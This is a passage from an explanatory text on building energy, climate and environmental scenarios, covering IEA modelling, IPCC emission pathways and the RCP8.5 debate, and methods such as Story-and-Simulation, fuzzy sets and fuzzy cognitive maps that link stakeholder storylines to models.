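The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* contains much less narrative. It mostly defines a scenario by specifying which government policies to take into account, then uses the Global Energy and Climate Model to calculate the results.

The IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model* describes a large simulation built up from individual energy uses. Demand for electricity, oil products, gas and other fuels determines how much power stations, refineries and mines must produce. In the 2024 version of the IEA's documentation, the supply calculations produce energy prices, which then affect demand. A higher gas price, for example, will lead some households to use less gas. The model repeats this exchange between supply and demand before the analysts assess emissions. Unlike the loop in IIASA's diagram, this one does not affect economic growth.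 IEA (2025) takes growth up to 2030 from the International Monetary Fund, at 3 per cent a year for the world, and derives later growth from outside forecasts and a standard model of labour, capital and productivity.

Every scenario in an edition uses the same economic growth and population. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, because a difference between two of them cannot come from one world being richer. But it excludes a future like Surge, which is defined by faster growth.

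The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) applies different policy rules in two of its scenarios. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place in August 2026 and assumes nothing further once they expire. The Stated Policies Scenario also includes concrete proposals and official strategies, extends expiring policies at a similar pace, and lets new technologies spread faster. In an invented example, a solar panel subsidy due to end in 2028 would end on schedule in the first scenario, but support would continue in the second. Neither scenario assumes that governments meet aspirational goals such as those of the Paris Agreement.

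For the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the analysts instead start with the goal and work out what would achieve it. *AI 2040*, an AI scenario, later cited this approach as a precedent. In 2025 the IEA changed the scenario's story because emissions had stayed high and the old pathway no longer fitted them. In the revised version, warming peaks just below 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for several decades. Getting back below 1.5°C by 2100 requires carbon dioxide removal technologies that are unproven at large scale.

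The 2026 edition reflects the conflict in the Middle East, which disrupted energy exports from the Gulf. The analysts assume that the constraints ease at the start of 2027 and that ships pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of that year. Most governments had not yet turned their reactions into policy, so a scenario based on current law would omit those reactions. The IEA therefore added an Additional Response Case, in which governments carry out ideas that so far appear only in speeches. It also added a Low Hormuz Case to examine how the world could manage without energy shipments through the strait. It left out the Announced Pledges Scenario, in which governments keep all their climate promises.

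The IEA's best-known failure concerns solar power. Through the 2010s, the main scenario in successive editions of the *Outlook* showed yearly solar installations leveling off or growing slowly. Actual installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to well over 100 in 2020. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, plotted the editions on a widely shared chart, where each edition's nearly flat line branches off the steeply rising curve of actual installations.

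The agency usually replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. It repeated the point in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), adding that there is "no single storyline about the future of energy". A scenario based on existing subsidies will fall short if governments later adopt new ones, which accounts for part of the gap. But the analysts also had to assume how fast panels would get cheaper and how fast factories could expand. A scenario can therefore be wrong about what will happen under given policies, even if the analysts never claimed that those policies would stay the same. Errors in the same direction for a decade suggest that some of these non-policy assumptions were too cautious.

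According to the 2026 documentation, the Current Policies Scenario tends to show new technologies growing more slowly than in recent years. Anyone who reads that scenario as business as usual is therefore expecting a slowdown that comes partly from the IEA's choice to be cautious about technology.

### AI as an input

In April 2025 the IEA published *Energy and AI*, which estimates electricity demand under several accounts of AI's growth. It estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity.

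As an illustration, a million servers that each draw 5 kilowatts on average use about 44 terawatt-hours in a year, and if cooling and other equipment add a quarter, the total is about 55. Modellers therefore have to turn a story about AI into figures for the number of servers, the power each one draws, how heavily they are used and how much energy the building wastes. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres' electricity consumption more than doubles to about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, and three other cases are based on different stories.

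| Case | What the IEA assumes | Data-centre electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building | about 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current industry projections and regulation | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for computing, met with better hardware and software | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | about 700 TWh |

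The highest figure is almost two and a half times the lowest. The spread comes from the analysts' assumptions about AI. They can then use the energy model to work out which power stations might meet the demand and what those stations would emit.

In Shell's Surge scenario, AI makes workers more productive, and the extra income raises demand for energy of every kind. The IEA's cases count the electricity that the computers themselves use. If AI did speed up growth as much as it does in Surge, the additional cars, factories and air conditioners might well add more to energy demand than the data centres, and they would not appear in the table. The Base Case also relies on the industry's expectations of server sales. If those are too high, the electricity figure will be too high by much the same proportion, even if the IEA models the power stations carefully.

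## Story-and-Simulation in environmental assessments

By the 1990s, research on the world's environmental future had split into computer simulations and written narratives. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study of the world's ecosystems that the UN launched in 2000, describes the two streams as largely separate. International assessments needed both, because engineers and treaty negotiators wanted figures, while the public wanted an account of the future it could follow.

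The sponsors of the World Water Vision wanted to convince the world that its water crisis was urgent. They appointed a panel of 17 technical experts and stakeholders. Some members wanted storylines, because the public would read them and they could reflect many opinions. Others wanted numbers, because scientists and engineers would expect them. Alcamo reports that they decided to use both. After two rounds of storylines and model runs, the organisers posted the scenarios on a website, discussed them at regional meetings and worked the comments into the final text.

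Alcamo credits the combination of words and numbers with helping the scenarios raise public awareness, which was their purpose. But he had taken part in the exercise he was judging, and scenarios can raise awareness without being sound.

### The IPCC's emission scenarios

The IPCC's scenarios had to be numerical because climate models need future greenhouse gas emissions as an input. According to the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, the set the IPCC published in 1992 was the first to give global estimates for the full range of greenhouse gases. Alcamo and others evaluated that set in 1995. They asked for a more open procedure with a wider range of viewpoints, a clear statement of the assumptions, and a check that those assumptions were consistent.

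The IPCC therefore added storylines to its next set of scenarios, known as SRES after the special report that presented it in 2000. SRES had 54 authors and six modelling teams, though usually only 10 to 15 authors came to the meetings. It gave priority to the calculations and used the storylines mainly to explain the choice of inputs, whereas the World Water Vision conveyed its message through storylines and used calculations to support them.

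Each team used an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, energy, land and climate in one calculation. Such models contain thousands of equations, but a simple identity shows which quantities matter most for carbon dioxide from energy:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy

SRES had four families of scenarios. In A1, economies grow fast and new technology spreads quickly. A2 is a world of self-reliant regions that keep their local identities. B1 has the same population as A1, but its economy shifts towards services and clean technology. In B2, people look for local solutions to environmental and social problems.

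The A1 storyline already contains many numbers. World population reaches nine billion by 2050 and falls to about seven billion by 2100. The economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, while energy use per unit of output falls by 1.3 per cent a year. Energy use therefore grows by about 1.7 per cent a year (1.03 × 0.987 ≈ 1.017), which is a roughly sixfold increase between 1990 and 2100.

The main A1 storyline described a rich, inventive and globalised world but left open how much carbon its energy use would emit, so the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios divided A1 into versions with different technologies. In the version that relies on fossil fuels, the world emits about 30 billion tonnes of carbon from energy and industry in 2100. In the version that relies mostly on other sources, it emits about 4 billion, although population, income and energy use are nearly the same. The main storyline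 alone therefore did not determine whether emissions would end up very high or fairly low.

The economists Ian Castles and David Henderson criticised another input. In several storylines, poor countries close much of their income gap with rich ones. The modellers mostly measured that gap at market exchange rates, which make poor countries look poorer than they are because many things cost less there. Suppose a country has a tenth of a rich country's income at market rates, but a quarter after correcting for prices. To reach half the rich country's income, it must grow fivefold relative to the rich country on the first measure, but only twofold on the second. Castles and Henderson argued that SRES had therefore exaggerated growth and emissions. The SRES team replied that market rates also exaggerate how much energy poor countries use per unit of income, so the two errors largely cancel. This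 is a good defence of the emissions figures but a weaker one of the income figures, which other researchers used to estimate how well poor countries could cope with climate change.

According to Kosow, Schweizer and Kriegler later reconstructed the assumptions in the SRES storylines about how factors such as population and income are linked. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set left out several fully consistent futures.

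### The procedure in ten steps

In *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* (2001), Alcamo turned this experience into a general procedure called Story-and-Simulation (SAS). In SAS, a small scenario team of the sponsors' representatives and some experts runs the exercise. A larger scenario panel of stakeholders, policymakers and other experts supplies the ideas, and modelling teams do the calculations.

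1. The sponsors set up the scenario team and the panel.
2. The team proposes goals and an outline for the scenarios.
3. The panel revises these and drafts the storylines.
4. The team turns the drafts into numbers for the driving forces, such as population and economic growth.
5. The modellers use these inputs to calculate indicators, such as emissions or water shortages.
6. The modellers present their results at the panel's next meeting, and the panel revises the storylines.
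7. The groups repeat steps 4 to 6 until they have an acceptable draft of both storylines and numbers.
8. The team sends the draft out for wider review.
9. The team and panel revise the scenarios in response.
10. The team publishes the final version.

The procedure has no test for when a draft is "acceptable". The rounds stop when the participants are satisfied or there are no meetings left, and a reader of the final report may not be able to tell which. Step 4 also gives the scenario team a lot of discretion. If the panel writes that a region has "strong growth", the team can enter 3 or 5 per cent a year. After 50 years, the economy would be about two and a half times as large at 5 per cent as at 3 per cent.

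In step 6 the panel changes its storylines, but the models don't have to change. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) observes that SAS seems designed for projects in which the models already exist. This is practical because a global model takes years to build. But if a storyline includes a process that the model lacks, the panel can't expect the modelers to calculate it in the next round.

Alcamo sees several advantages in combining storylines with models. A panel can bring in the views of many stakeholders and experts, and most people find a storyline easier to read than a table. Established models supply the numbers that scientists and officials need, and many of these models have already passed some scientific review. He also argues that models can be used to check the storylines for consistency. Kosow found that later authors often repeated this claim without explaining how to carry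 out the check. She cites PRELUDE, a European land-use project whose organisers reported difficulty keeping the models' inputs consistent with the storylines.

One of the two main drawbacks Alcamo names is that nobody can reproduce storylines that rest on unstated assumptions. He suggested that panels diagram the causes and effects they have in mind, and some later projects used fuzzy cognitive maps for this. Modellers may interpret even a written storyline differently. The IPCC gives the example of the word "region", which one modeller may take to mean a continent and another a province.

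The second drawback Alcamo identifies concerns the conversion of words into numbers and back again, for which he proposed fuzzy sets. He also warns that an exact figure, such as 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, can make people think they know more about the future than they do. Further rounds of SAS do not solve this problem, because they can bring the figure closer to the storyline without making either more likely to be right.

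### The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment

Alcamo also helped lead the work on methods for the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, whose four scenarios run to 2050. In Global Orchestration, a connected world puts trade and growth first and repairs environmental damage after it appears. In Order from Strength, countries turn inward and worry about security. In Adapting Mosaic, communities learn to manage their local ecosystems. In TechnoGarden, people rely on green technology and engineered landscapes.

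The modellers ran several existing models in a chain. IMPACT calculated how much food each part of the world would grow. IMAGE used these production figures to calculate where farmland would have to expand on a global grid. It also calculated emissions and climate change. WaterGAP estimated water supply and use, and other models covered fisheries and biodiversity.

For plants, the researchers used a relationship between the area of a habitat and the number of species it can support:

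S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants that ecologists estimate from field data. If z is 0.25 (an illustrative value) and half of a habitat disappears, the number of species it can support falls by about 16 per cent. The modellers turned a storyline's remark about technical progress into a growth rate for crop yields. Higher yields meant less new farmland, which left more habitat for plants, and from the area of habitat the modellers could estimate how many species would be lost. An error in the growth rate would affect every later result.

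The models left out much of what the scenarios were about. Nakićenović, McGlade and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned for Scenario Analysis* that the models could not represent thresholds beyond which an ecosystem changes abruptly, or how damaged ecosystems affect society in return. Rainfall matters more than temperature to many ecosystems, but the climate models projected it less accurately. The modellers could calculate some of the goods and protection that ecosystems provide, but not their cultural value or supporting processes such as nutrient cycling. They could seldom estimate how the changes would affect human well-being.

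The storylines described many things that the models did not calculate, including some of the most serious events in the scenarios, such as sudden ecological collapses. Nakićenović and colleagues say the model results are at best a crude lower bound on the consequences of each scenario, because many trade-offs between ecosystem services were never quantified.

Using one integrated assessment model and one climate model also made the future look more certain. In the four scenarios, the world warms by 1.6 to 2°C by 2050. Nakićenović and colleagues contrast this with the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C, which came from several models, and conclude that they probably underestimated the climate effects. But part of the difference arises because the IPCC's range is for the end of the century, after its scenarios have had another 50 years to diverge.

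The modellers did a second round of calculations. A technical report by Märker covers this round and the harmonisation of inputs with the storylines. Looking back, Nakićenović and colleagues thought a high level of consistency perhaps required two or three full rounds, with enough time between the stages. They also wanted models that included more of the processes in the storylines. They describe the conversion of words into inputs as ad hoc, "although consistent", and say the use of results to revise the storylines was also ad hoc.

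The meaning of consistency in this exercise is also unclear. Kosow points out that *Methodology for Developing the MA Scenarios*, by Alcamo, van Vuuren and colleagues, uses the idea in at least four ways: agreement with current knowledge, among the parts of a storyline, between storylines and models, and between one model and the next. For example, IMAGE's farmland could match IMPACT's food production exactly while both misrepresented the storyline.

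### ALARM and its shocks

ALARM, a European project on threats to biodiversity that ran from 2004 to 2009, tried to deal with sudden events more directly. Joachim Spangenberg led its scenario work. One of its three main storylines follows free-market growth, and another follows a determined move towards sustainability. The third, named BAMBU for "business as might be usual", continues the policies the European Union had already decided on. The team then added three shocks: a failure of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, a jump in energy prices and a pandemic.

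A storyline can include a pandemic in one sentence, but an economic model fitted to decades of fairly steady growth provides little information about one. The shocks therefore relied more heavily on the narrative. They were still useful because they made readers consider events that would never appear in a smooth projection.

ALARM took its climate projections from SRES. It paired the growth storyline with the fossil-fuel version of A1, BAMBU with A2, and the sustainability storyline with B1. This saved years of work, but it joined each European storyline to emissions from a different global storyline. A2 describes self-reliant regions with fast population growth, which few readers would expect from BAMBU's continuation of EU policy.

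### Separating the emissions from the stories

Climate researchers later built this kind of pairing into their scenarios. With SRES, they could not run their climate models until the storylines and emissions were ready, and researchers who studied the effects of climate change had to wait for those runs. To save time, they began the next set with four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which describe greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate up to 2100. Each came from an existing scenario produced with a different integrated assessment model. The number in a pathway's name is its approximate radiative forcing in 2100, the extra heating of the planet in watts per square metre, which ranges from 2.6 in RCP2.6 to 8.5 in RCP8.5.

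While climate modellers worked with the RCPs, other researchers wrote five stories about society, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They chose the five to cover different combinations of how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a warmer climate.

| Pathway | Story | World population in 2100 | Model for the reference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Sustainability | 6.9 billion | IMAGE |
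| SSP2 | Middle of the road | 9.0 billion | MESSAGE-GLOBIOM |
| SSP3 | Rivalry between regions | 12.6 billion | AIM/CGE |
| SSP4 | Inequality | 9.3 billion | GCAM |
| SSP5 | Growth based on fossil fuels | 7.4 billion | REMIND-MAgPIE |

The narratives leave out new climate policy and the damage from climate change, so that researchers can add either one and measure its effect. Demographers first turned the narratives into figures for population and education, and economists did the same for income. The modelling teams then combined these figures with their own reading of the narratives on topics like energy technology and diet. The population figures in the table are from this original version.

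Six teams took part, and most of the narratives went through several models, an improvement on the Millennium Assessment's single climate and energy calculation. If two models start from the same narrative, population and income but give different emissions, the difference must come from the models or from how each team interpreted the rest of the story. Agreement between models is not fully independent confirmation, because the teams share data and methods.

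To combine a story with a lower level of forcing, a team adds climate policies, usually including a price on carbon, until the model reaches the target. SSP1-2.6, for example, is the sustainability story with enough policy to bring forcing down to 2.6. However, no team could reach 2.6 from SSP3, and without climate policy, only SSP5 produced emissions high enough for 8.5.

These failures clearly show how a model's result can limit what a story contains. But "no solution" here means that the model could not reach the target under its assumptions. For SSP3, these included slow and uneven cooperation on climate policy, which the researchers had derived from the story of rivalry. The result indicates how hard it would be to cut emissions in such a world, but it does not prove that reaching the target is physically impossible.

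### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

The separation also made it easy to use a pathway without knowing its story. RCP8.5 came from MESSAGE, a descendant of the IIASA energy model that Keepin had criticised. In the underlying scenario, the world has about 12 billion people in 2100, incomes and energy efficiency improve slowly, coal use grows greatly, and governments adopt no climate policy. Keywan Riahi and his colleagues developed the scenario and presented its emissions as high compared with those of other scenarios in the literature.

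RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs without policies to limit emissions, so many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and treated its warming as what would happen if governments did nothing more. But it also assumed a population of 12 billion and a coal boom, which a future without climate policy need not have. Climate modellers could run the pathway without seeing these assumptions because their models needed only its data on gases and land use.

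The SSPs attached a second story to the number 8.5. In SSP5-8.5, the world has about 7.4 billion people in 2100, and they are far richer than those in the original scenario. They use so much fossil energy that forcing reaches much the same level. Anyone who cited 8.5 as the expected future was relying on either a crowded, fairly poor world or a less populous, very rich one, and often did not specify which.

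In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop calling the RCP8.5 scenario "business as usual". They noted that reaching it would generally require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They judged that policies at the time pointed to warming of around 3°C by 2100. The IPCC's best estimate for SSP5-8.5 is 4.4°C in the last two decades of the century.

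Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of those in RCP8.5, and that the pathway was the best match up to 2050 under existing and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match for 2050 depended on high emissions from land-use change, while the IEA's projections for fossil fuels were well below RCP8.5. The match up to 2020 is weak evidence because the four RCPs had not yet moved far apart by then, much as World3's runs look alike before growth ends.

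Other defences of RCP8.5 do not depend on the forecast. A large amount of warming stands out more clearly from the natural variation in a climate model, so RCP8.5 helps researchers see how the climate responds. Researchers can also use it to examine severe risks. If warming causes forests and thawing soils to release more carbon than expected, greenhouse gas concentrations could become very high even with lower emissions from industry. These are good reasons to run a high scenario, but they do not show that it is the expected result of current policy.

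The newest scenario set for climate models, ScenarioMIP for CMIP7, drops SSP5-8.5. Detlef van Vuuren and the other designers judge its emissions to have become implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario has lower emissions, though it still explores a future in which governments weaken their climate policies. They also removed some very low pathways that assumed emission cuts in the 2020s which did not happen.

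Many published studies still use the old pathway, RCP8.5. Some of their findings remain useful if a reader ignores the dates. A calculation of what 2°C of warming does to wheat yields may hold reasonably well whether the world reaches 2°C in the 2040s, as it does in many RCP8.5 runs, or later. But an estimate of the damage by 2090 under "business as usual" depends on the pathway's assumption about how much coal will be burned.

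## Turning words into numbers and settling conflicts

A scenario panel usually starts with a story and no numbers, unlike the many users of RCP8.5 who had its numbers without its story. The panel might write that water use "falls strongly", but the model needs a percentage. In the river example, farms take 3 cubic kilometres a year and the river can spare only 2, so the story is feasible if "strongly" means 40 per cent but not if it means 30.

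### Translation tables

Many teams start with a table. Experts mark how much each model variable changes in each storyline, on a short scale from a very strong decrease (−−−) to a very strong increase (+++), and then choose a number for each mark. Kok and van Delden (2009), in *Combining two approaches of integrated scenario development to combat desertification*, did this for the Guadalentín, a dry watershed in south-eastern Spain. Their marks for changes in land area up to 2030 included these:

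| Scenario | Agriculture | Tourism | Towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple threats: drought, mass tourism, smallholders disappear | −− | +++ | ++ |
| Local sustainability: ecotourism and small farms | 0 | + | + |
| Running dry: no canal brings water from the Ebro | −−− | 0 | − |

The table makes the researchers treat every story the same way, and readers can check the marks against the text. But someone still has to decide how many hectares a mark such as +++ stands for.

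Much of what the local participants cared about did not fit such a table. They talked at length about unhappiness, the loss of cultural identity and the low standing of farming as a profession. The model covered land use, water, soils and crops, so the researchers discussed each of these concerns with local partners until they had linked it to a parameter. They also had to make many small assumptions of their own, such as that ecotourists prefer scenic landscapes and do not cluster as golf courses do.

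Some projects ask participants for the figures. In SCENES, a project on Europe's fresh water up to 2050, participants filled out questionnaires on how much population, GDP and technology would change. The team collected these answers for seven regions and used them in a global water model (Bärlund, Flörke and colleagues, 2011, *Bridging the gap between qualitative and quantitative*). But a regional figure may not suit a single river basin. When a later project, BINGO, reused two of the SCENES storylines, its researchers translated them again for six research sites (van Alphen, 2018, *Future Land and Water Use Scenarios*).

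### Fuzzy sets and a worked example

A table of marks also hides disagreement about words, because people may differ on how large a "strong fall" is. With fuzzy sets, the participants choose a word for each variable in the story, and each person gives a numerical range for that word. The researchers then combine the ranges into one value. Kasper Kok of Wageningen University, who helped develop this use of fuzzy sets, told the magazine Options (2014) that they are called fuzzy because "we allow them to be uncertain". The ranges for "low" and "high" may even overlap.

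Suppose five people say what they mean by a strong fall in water use.

| Participant | Range for "strong fall" |
|---|---|
| Farmer | 10–20% |
| Official | 20–30% |
| Engineer | 20–40% |
| Ecologist | 30–50% |
| Campaigner | 40–80% |

The lowest of the ten figures is 10, the highest is 80 and the median is 30. The researchers draw a triangle over these three points. Its height at any percentage is the degree of membership, which runs from 0 (not a strong fall at all) to 1 (fully a strong fall):

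membership = (x − 10) / 20, for x between 10 and 30

membership = (80 − x) / 50, for x between 30 and 80

A fall of 20 per cent has a membership of 0.5, a fall of 30 per cent has 1, and a fall of 40 per cent has 0.8. These figures measure how well each percentage fits the word and are not probabilities. A fall of 20 per cent could also belong partly to "moderate fall".

The model needs a single number, so the researchers take the triangle's centroid, the point where it would balance if they cut it out of card. Its horizontal position is the average of the three corners:

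(10 + 30 + 80) / 3 = 40

With a fall of 40 per cent, the farms' use drops from 3 cubic kilometres to 1.8, and the river stays healthy.

If the campaigner had answered 40–50 per cent, the median would still be 30, but the highest figure would be 50, so the centroid would move to (10 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 30. The farms would then use 2.1 cubic kilometres, slightly more than the river can spare. Even with the other four people's answers unchanged, one person's upper limit can determine whether the story and the model agree.

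Pedde, Kok and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging uncertainty concepts across narratives and simulations in environmental scenarios*, acknowledge that the centroid is more sensitive to extreme answers than the median, but they used it because they considered it the most central value of the three corners. They kept all outliers except physically impossible figures because they considered each participant's reading of a word equally valid. This is fair to the participants, but it gives the most extreme answers a lot of influence. In the example, the 10 and the 80 together account for two-thirds of the weight in the average.

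Their project covered Europe as a whole, Scotland, Hungary, Iberia and Central Asia. For changes in Europe's food imports since 2010, the method gave these values:

| Word | Change in food imports |
|---|---|
| High increase | +88% |
| Low increase | +22% |
| No change | 0% |
| Low decrease | −27% |
| High decrease | −63% |

In the European version of SSP1, the sustainability pathway, participants chose a low increase for 2025 and 2055 and a high decrease by 2100. The model therefore received +22, +22 and −63 per cent. A "high increase" was a bigger change than a "high decrease", a difference that a table with equal steps would not have included.

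In a two-day workshop, participants had time to quantify only three or four variables. The team chose variables that the model was sensitive to and that most of those invited knew something about. The modellers set the values for a much wider range of inputs themselves, with only verbal guidance from the participants, so even here most of the model's social and economic inputs still depended on the modellers' interpretation.

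Pedde's team also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. People in the same case study tended to report similar confidence whichever variable they were estimating. There was no obvious link between high confidence and reasonable figures, so weighting the answers by confidence would probably not have improved them.

When the researchers turned the ranges into probability distributions for the model, the result was close to uniform, meaning that values across the range were about equally likely. The centroid is then little more than a convenient default. Pedde and colleagues suggest sampling many values from the range and running the model with each. In the river example, this would show how many of the participants' meanings of "strong fall" leave the river healthy, which is more useful than knowing whether a 40 per cent fall does.

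### When the values move between rounds

In work published in 2014, Kok and his colleagues tested the effects of repeating this process. They drew on SCENES and on CLIMSAVE, a project on adapting to climate change. CLIMSAVE planned three sets of workshops for Europe and three for Scotland. In the first set, participants would work on storylines and comment on a mock-up of the modelling platform. In the later sets, they would use the platform to explore the effects of climate change and ways to adapt.

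The participants estimated key model parameters directly, using words and ranges. The team obtained usable values quickly and reported full consistency between the words in the stories and the numbers. That consistency largely follows from the method, since the participants themselves had said what the words meant. The large changes in the values from one round to the next were more informative. Kok's team concluded that stories and models need at least two rounds, and preferably three or more, to become consistent.

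The change could mean that people were learning, since someone who sees how a figure affects the model's results may realise that it was far too high. The change could also mean that the estimates were unreliable, and that people asked for an unfamiliar number gave whatever came to mind that day.

Two rounds of estimates cannot show whether a group is settling on a view or never had one. Suppose its value for "strong" economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year in the first round to 3.5 in the second. If the third round gives 3.3, the group may be settling on a view, but if it gives 1.8, the group probably never had one. This is a good reason for a third round, although the World Water Vision and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment both stopped at two.

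Participants may settle on values because they defer to the model or to a confident colleague. A team could check this by having some participants repeat the questionnaire before they see any results. If their answers change as much as everyone else's, the others have learned little from the model.

The participants may also change between rounds. Few farmers came to the first Guadalentín workshop, which was far from the study area and clashed with farm work, but more came to the second. If both workshops had set a value for a "strong fall in water use", that value might well have changed without anyone changing their mind. Researchers who want to measure learning therefore need to follow the same individuals from round to round. Until someone does that, it is best to treat the first round's values as provisional.

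### Where stories and models disagreed

In the Guadalentín, participants had drawn a map of the region in 2030 for the story of multiple threats. When Kok and van Delden compared it with the model's map, the areas of urban growth, tourism and abandoned land coincided almost completely. This match gives the story less support than it appears to, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the storyline by making tourist developments cluster more strongly and restricting new ones to the valley bottom.

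The clearest disagreement was about water. Local farmers said the region would be "doomed" without extra water from the planned canals. In the model run without the Ebro canal, more than 75 per cent of irrigated farming could remain profitable. The farmers may have exaggerated because they wanted the canals. But participants had also described a chain of departures from the countryside for social reasons, which the model left out. Both claims could be right, because land can be profitable even if nobody is willing to farm it.

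Participants also expected tourism to take over the region and local culture to fade. In the model, golf courses took up only a small part of the irrigated land. Towns grew substantially, but the researchers judged that this was probably not enough to cause the loss of identity in the story. The model itself did not calculate cultural identity.

The local sustainability story had a different problem, because its changes barely showed on a map. The participants had imagined new markets, different tourists and a change in culture, none of which takes up much land. The map for 2030 therefore looked so much like the map for 2000 that the researchers did not print it.

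Kok and van Delden traced the differences between the stories and the model to the assumptions behind each. They do not report revising either one, and they recommend more rounds in future work. In effect they published the disagreement, which was useful because readers can see that the dispute over irrigation depends partly on who would stay to farm. A survey of farming families could investigate that question.

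Trutnevyte and colleagues were more critical of the storyline in their study of British electricity. They described its mismatches with their models as things the storyline had overestimated or underestimated. In studies of this kind, the results usually go back to the people who wrote the storyline so they can adjust it.

Some of those mismatches are better reasons to change the story than others. Electricity supply and demand have to balance at every moment, so a storyline that relies on wind power and has too little back-up for a still winter evening needs more power stations, storage, cables or ways to cut demand. The complaint that demand fell too far is a weaker reason, because demand depends on how much people would insulate their homes or change their habits. The modellers had to assume that too, and their assumption may be no better than the storyline's.

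### Checking the story before running the model

Cross-impact balance analysis can catch some conflicts earlier by testing the parts of a story against one another. Experts list the main factors and give each one several possible states. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of the other factors, commonly from −3 to +3. To check a story, they take each factor in turn and total the scores that each of its possible states receives from the other factors' states in the story. The story is consistent if, for every factor, the state in the story scores at least as high as any alternative.

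In the river example, a high water price was one way to explain why farmers would use a third less water. Suppose the experts score a government that backs its farmers at −2 for a high price and +2 for a low one. They score expanding irrigation, which makes water scarcer, at +1 for a high price and −1 for a low one. The totals are −1 for a high price and +1 for a low one, so a story that combines this government and expanding irrigation with a high water price is inconsistent. Its writers need another explanation for the fall in water use. The river model could not have revealed this inconsistency because it does not include the government.

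In *The best of both worlds*, Kosow (2016) examined two ways of coupling this analysis to simulation. In the Lima water project, the team did the analysis first and used its results to write the storylines and set the numerical inputs. They then ran the simulation and combined it with the storylines. In the other case, researchers used the analysis to examine the assumptions about society in a group of existing models.

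Kosow identifies side effects of both approaches, including a loss of power for the modellers and the scenario group in Lima, and little room for creativity in the other case. The scores are also expert judgements, so if the experts are wrong about how governments treat farmers, they may reject a future that could well happen.

### Which side gives way

When the story and the model conflict, teams usually change the story, as in Story-and-Simulation. This is partly because a panel can rewrite a paragraph in an afternoon, while a modelling team may need months to build a new module. Trust matters too. *Your Vision or My Model*, on land-use scenarios for Europe, observes that combining stories and models requires people from different disciplines to accept different levels of trust in each other's methods.

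If a project always changes the story to fit the model, it loses much of what it invited people to contribute. López Muñoz (2025), in *Creating local storylines for climate mitigation and adaptation with policymakers across Europe*, notes that participants bring professional and personal knowledge of local conditions, and that including diverse groups makes scenarios more credible and legitimate. Participants whose views are overridden on every point have little reason to regard the result as theirs. The model also goes uncorrected where they were right.

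The range of futures may also shrink. In *A protocol to develop Shared Socio-economic Pathways for European agriculture*, Mitter, Techen and colleagues (2019) want storylines to be consistent but also creative, which includes surprises and clear differences between stories. They warn that these qualities can conflict. Models often handle abrupt changes worst, so a panel that removes whatever the model cannot reproduce will tend to produce smooth and rather similar futures.

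In Central Asia, the participants' ranges for GDP produced two scenarios with extreme growth. When offered trends based on the models instead, the participants kept their own. Pedde and colleagues then entered the participants' trend at the upper limit of what the models could represent, although actual growth in the region could exceed that limit. The researchers disclosed this compromise, so readers can tell that the models ran with less growth than the participants had chosen.

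## Fuzzy cognitive maps between stakeholders and models

Even if a panel agrees on a number for every word in its storyline, its view of what causes what can still differ from the causal links in the model. The Guadalentín model, for instance, left out the social reasons for leaving the countryside. A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of causes and effects with a signed weight on each arrow. Some researchers have proposed using one as a step between the storylines and the models in Story-and-Simulation, because stakeholders can draw it in a workshop and a spreadsheet can run it.

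The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced cognitive maps in the 1970s. In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko added degrees of influence, which made it possible to calculate with the maps.

### How a map runs

Each box in the map is a concept, such as "beef price" or "enforcement", and has a value. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that more of the cause brings more of the effect, and a negative weight means that it brings less. In every round, the computer works out each concept's next value from its causes:

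next value = f(sum of each cause's value × the weight of its arrow)

Here f is a squashing function, which keeps the result within a fixed range however large the sum is. A common choice is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which gives values between 0 and 1. Some researchers leave out f and use the sum itself.

Take an invented map with three concepts and no squashing function. The beef price stays at 1 and raises deforestation with a weight of 0.8. Deforestation raises enforcement (0.6), and enforcement lowers deforestation (−0.5). So in each round:

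deforestation = 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × previous enforcement

enforcement = 0.6 × previous deforestation

| Round | Deforestation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Settles at | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Once the values stop changing, the map has reached a steady state, in which every concept has the value its causes give it. In other maps, the values can shrink to zero, repeat in a cycle or, without a squashing function, grow forever.

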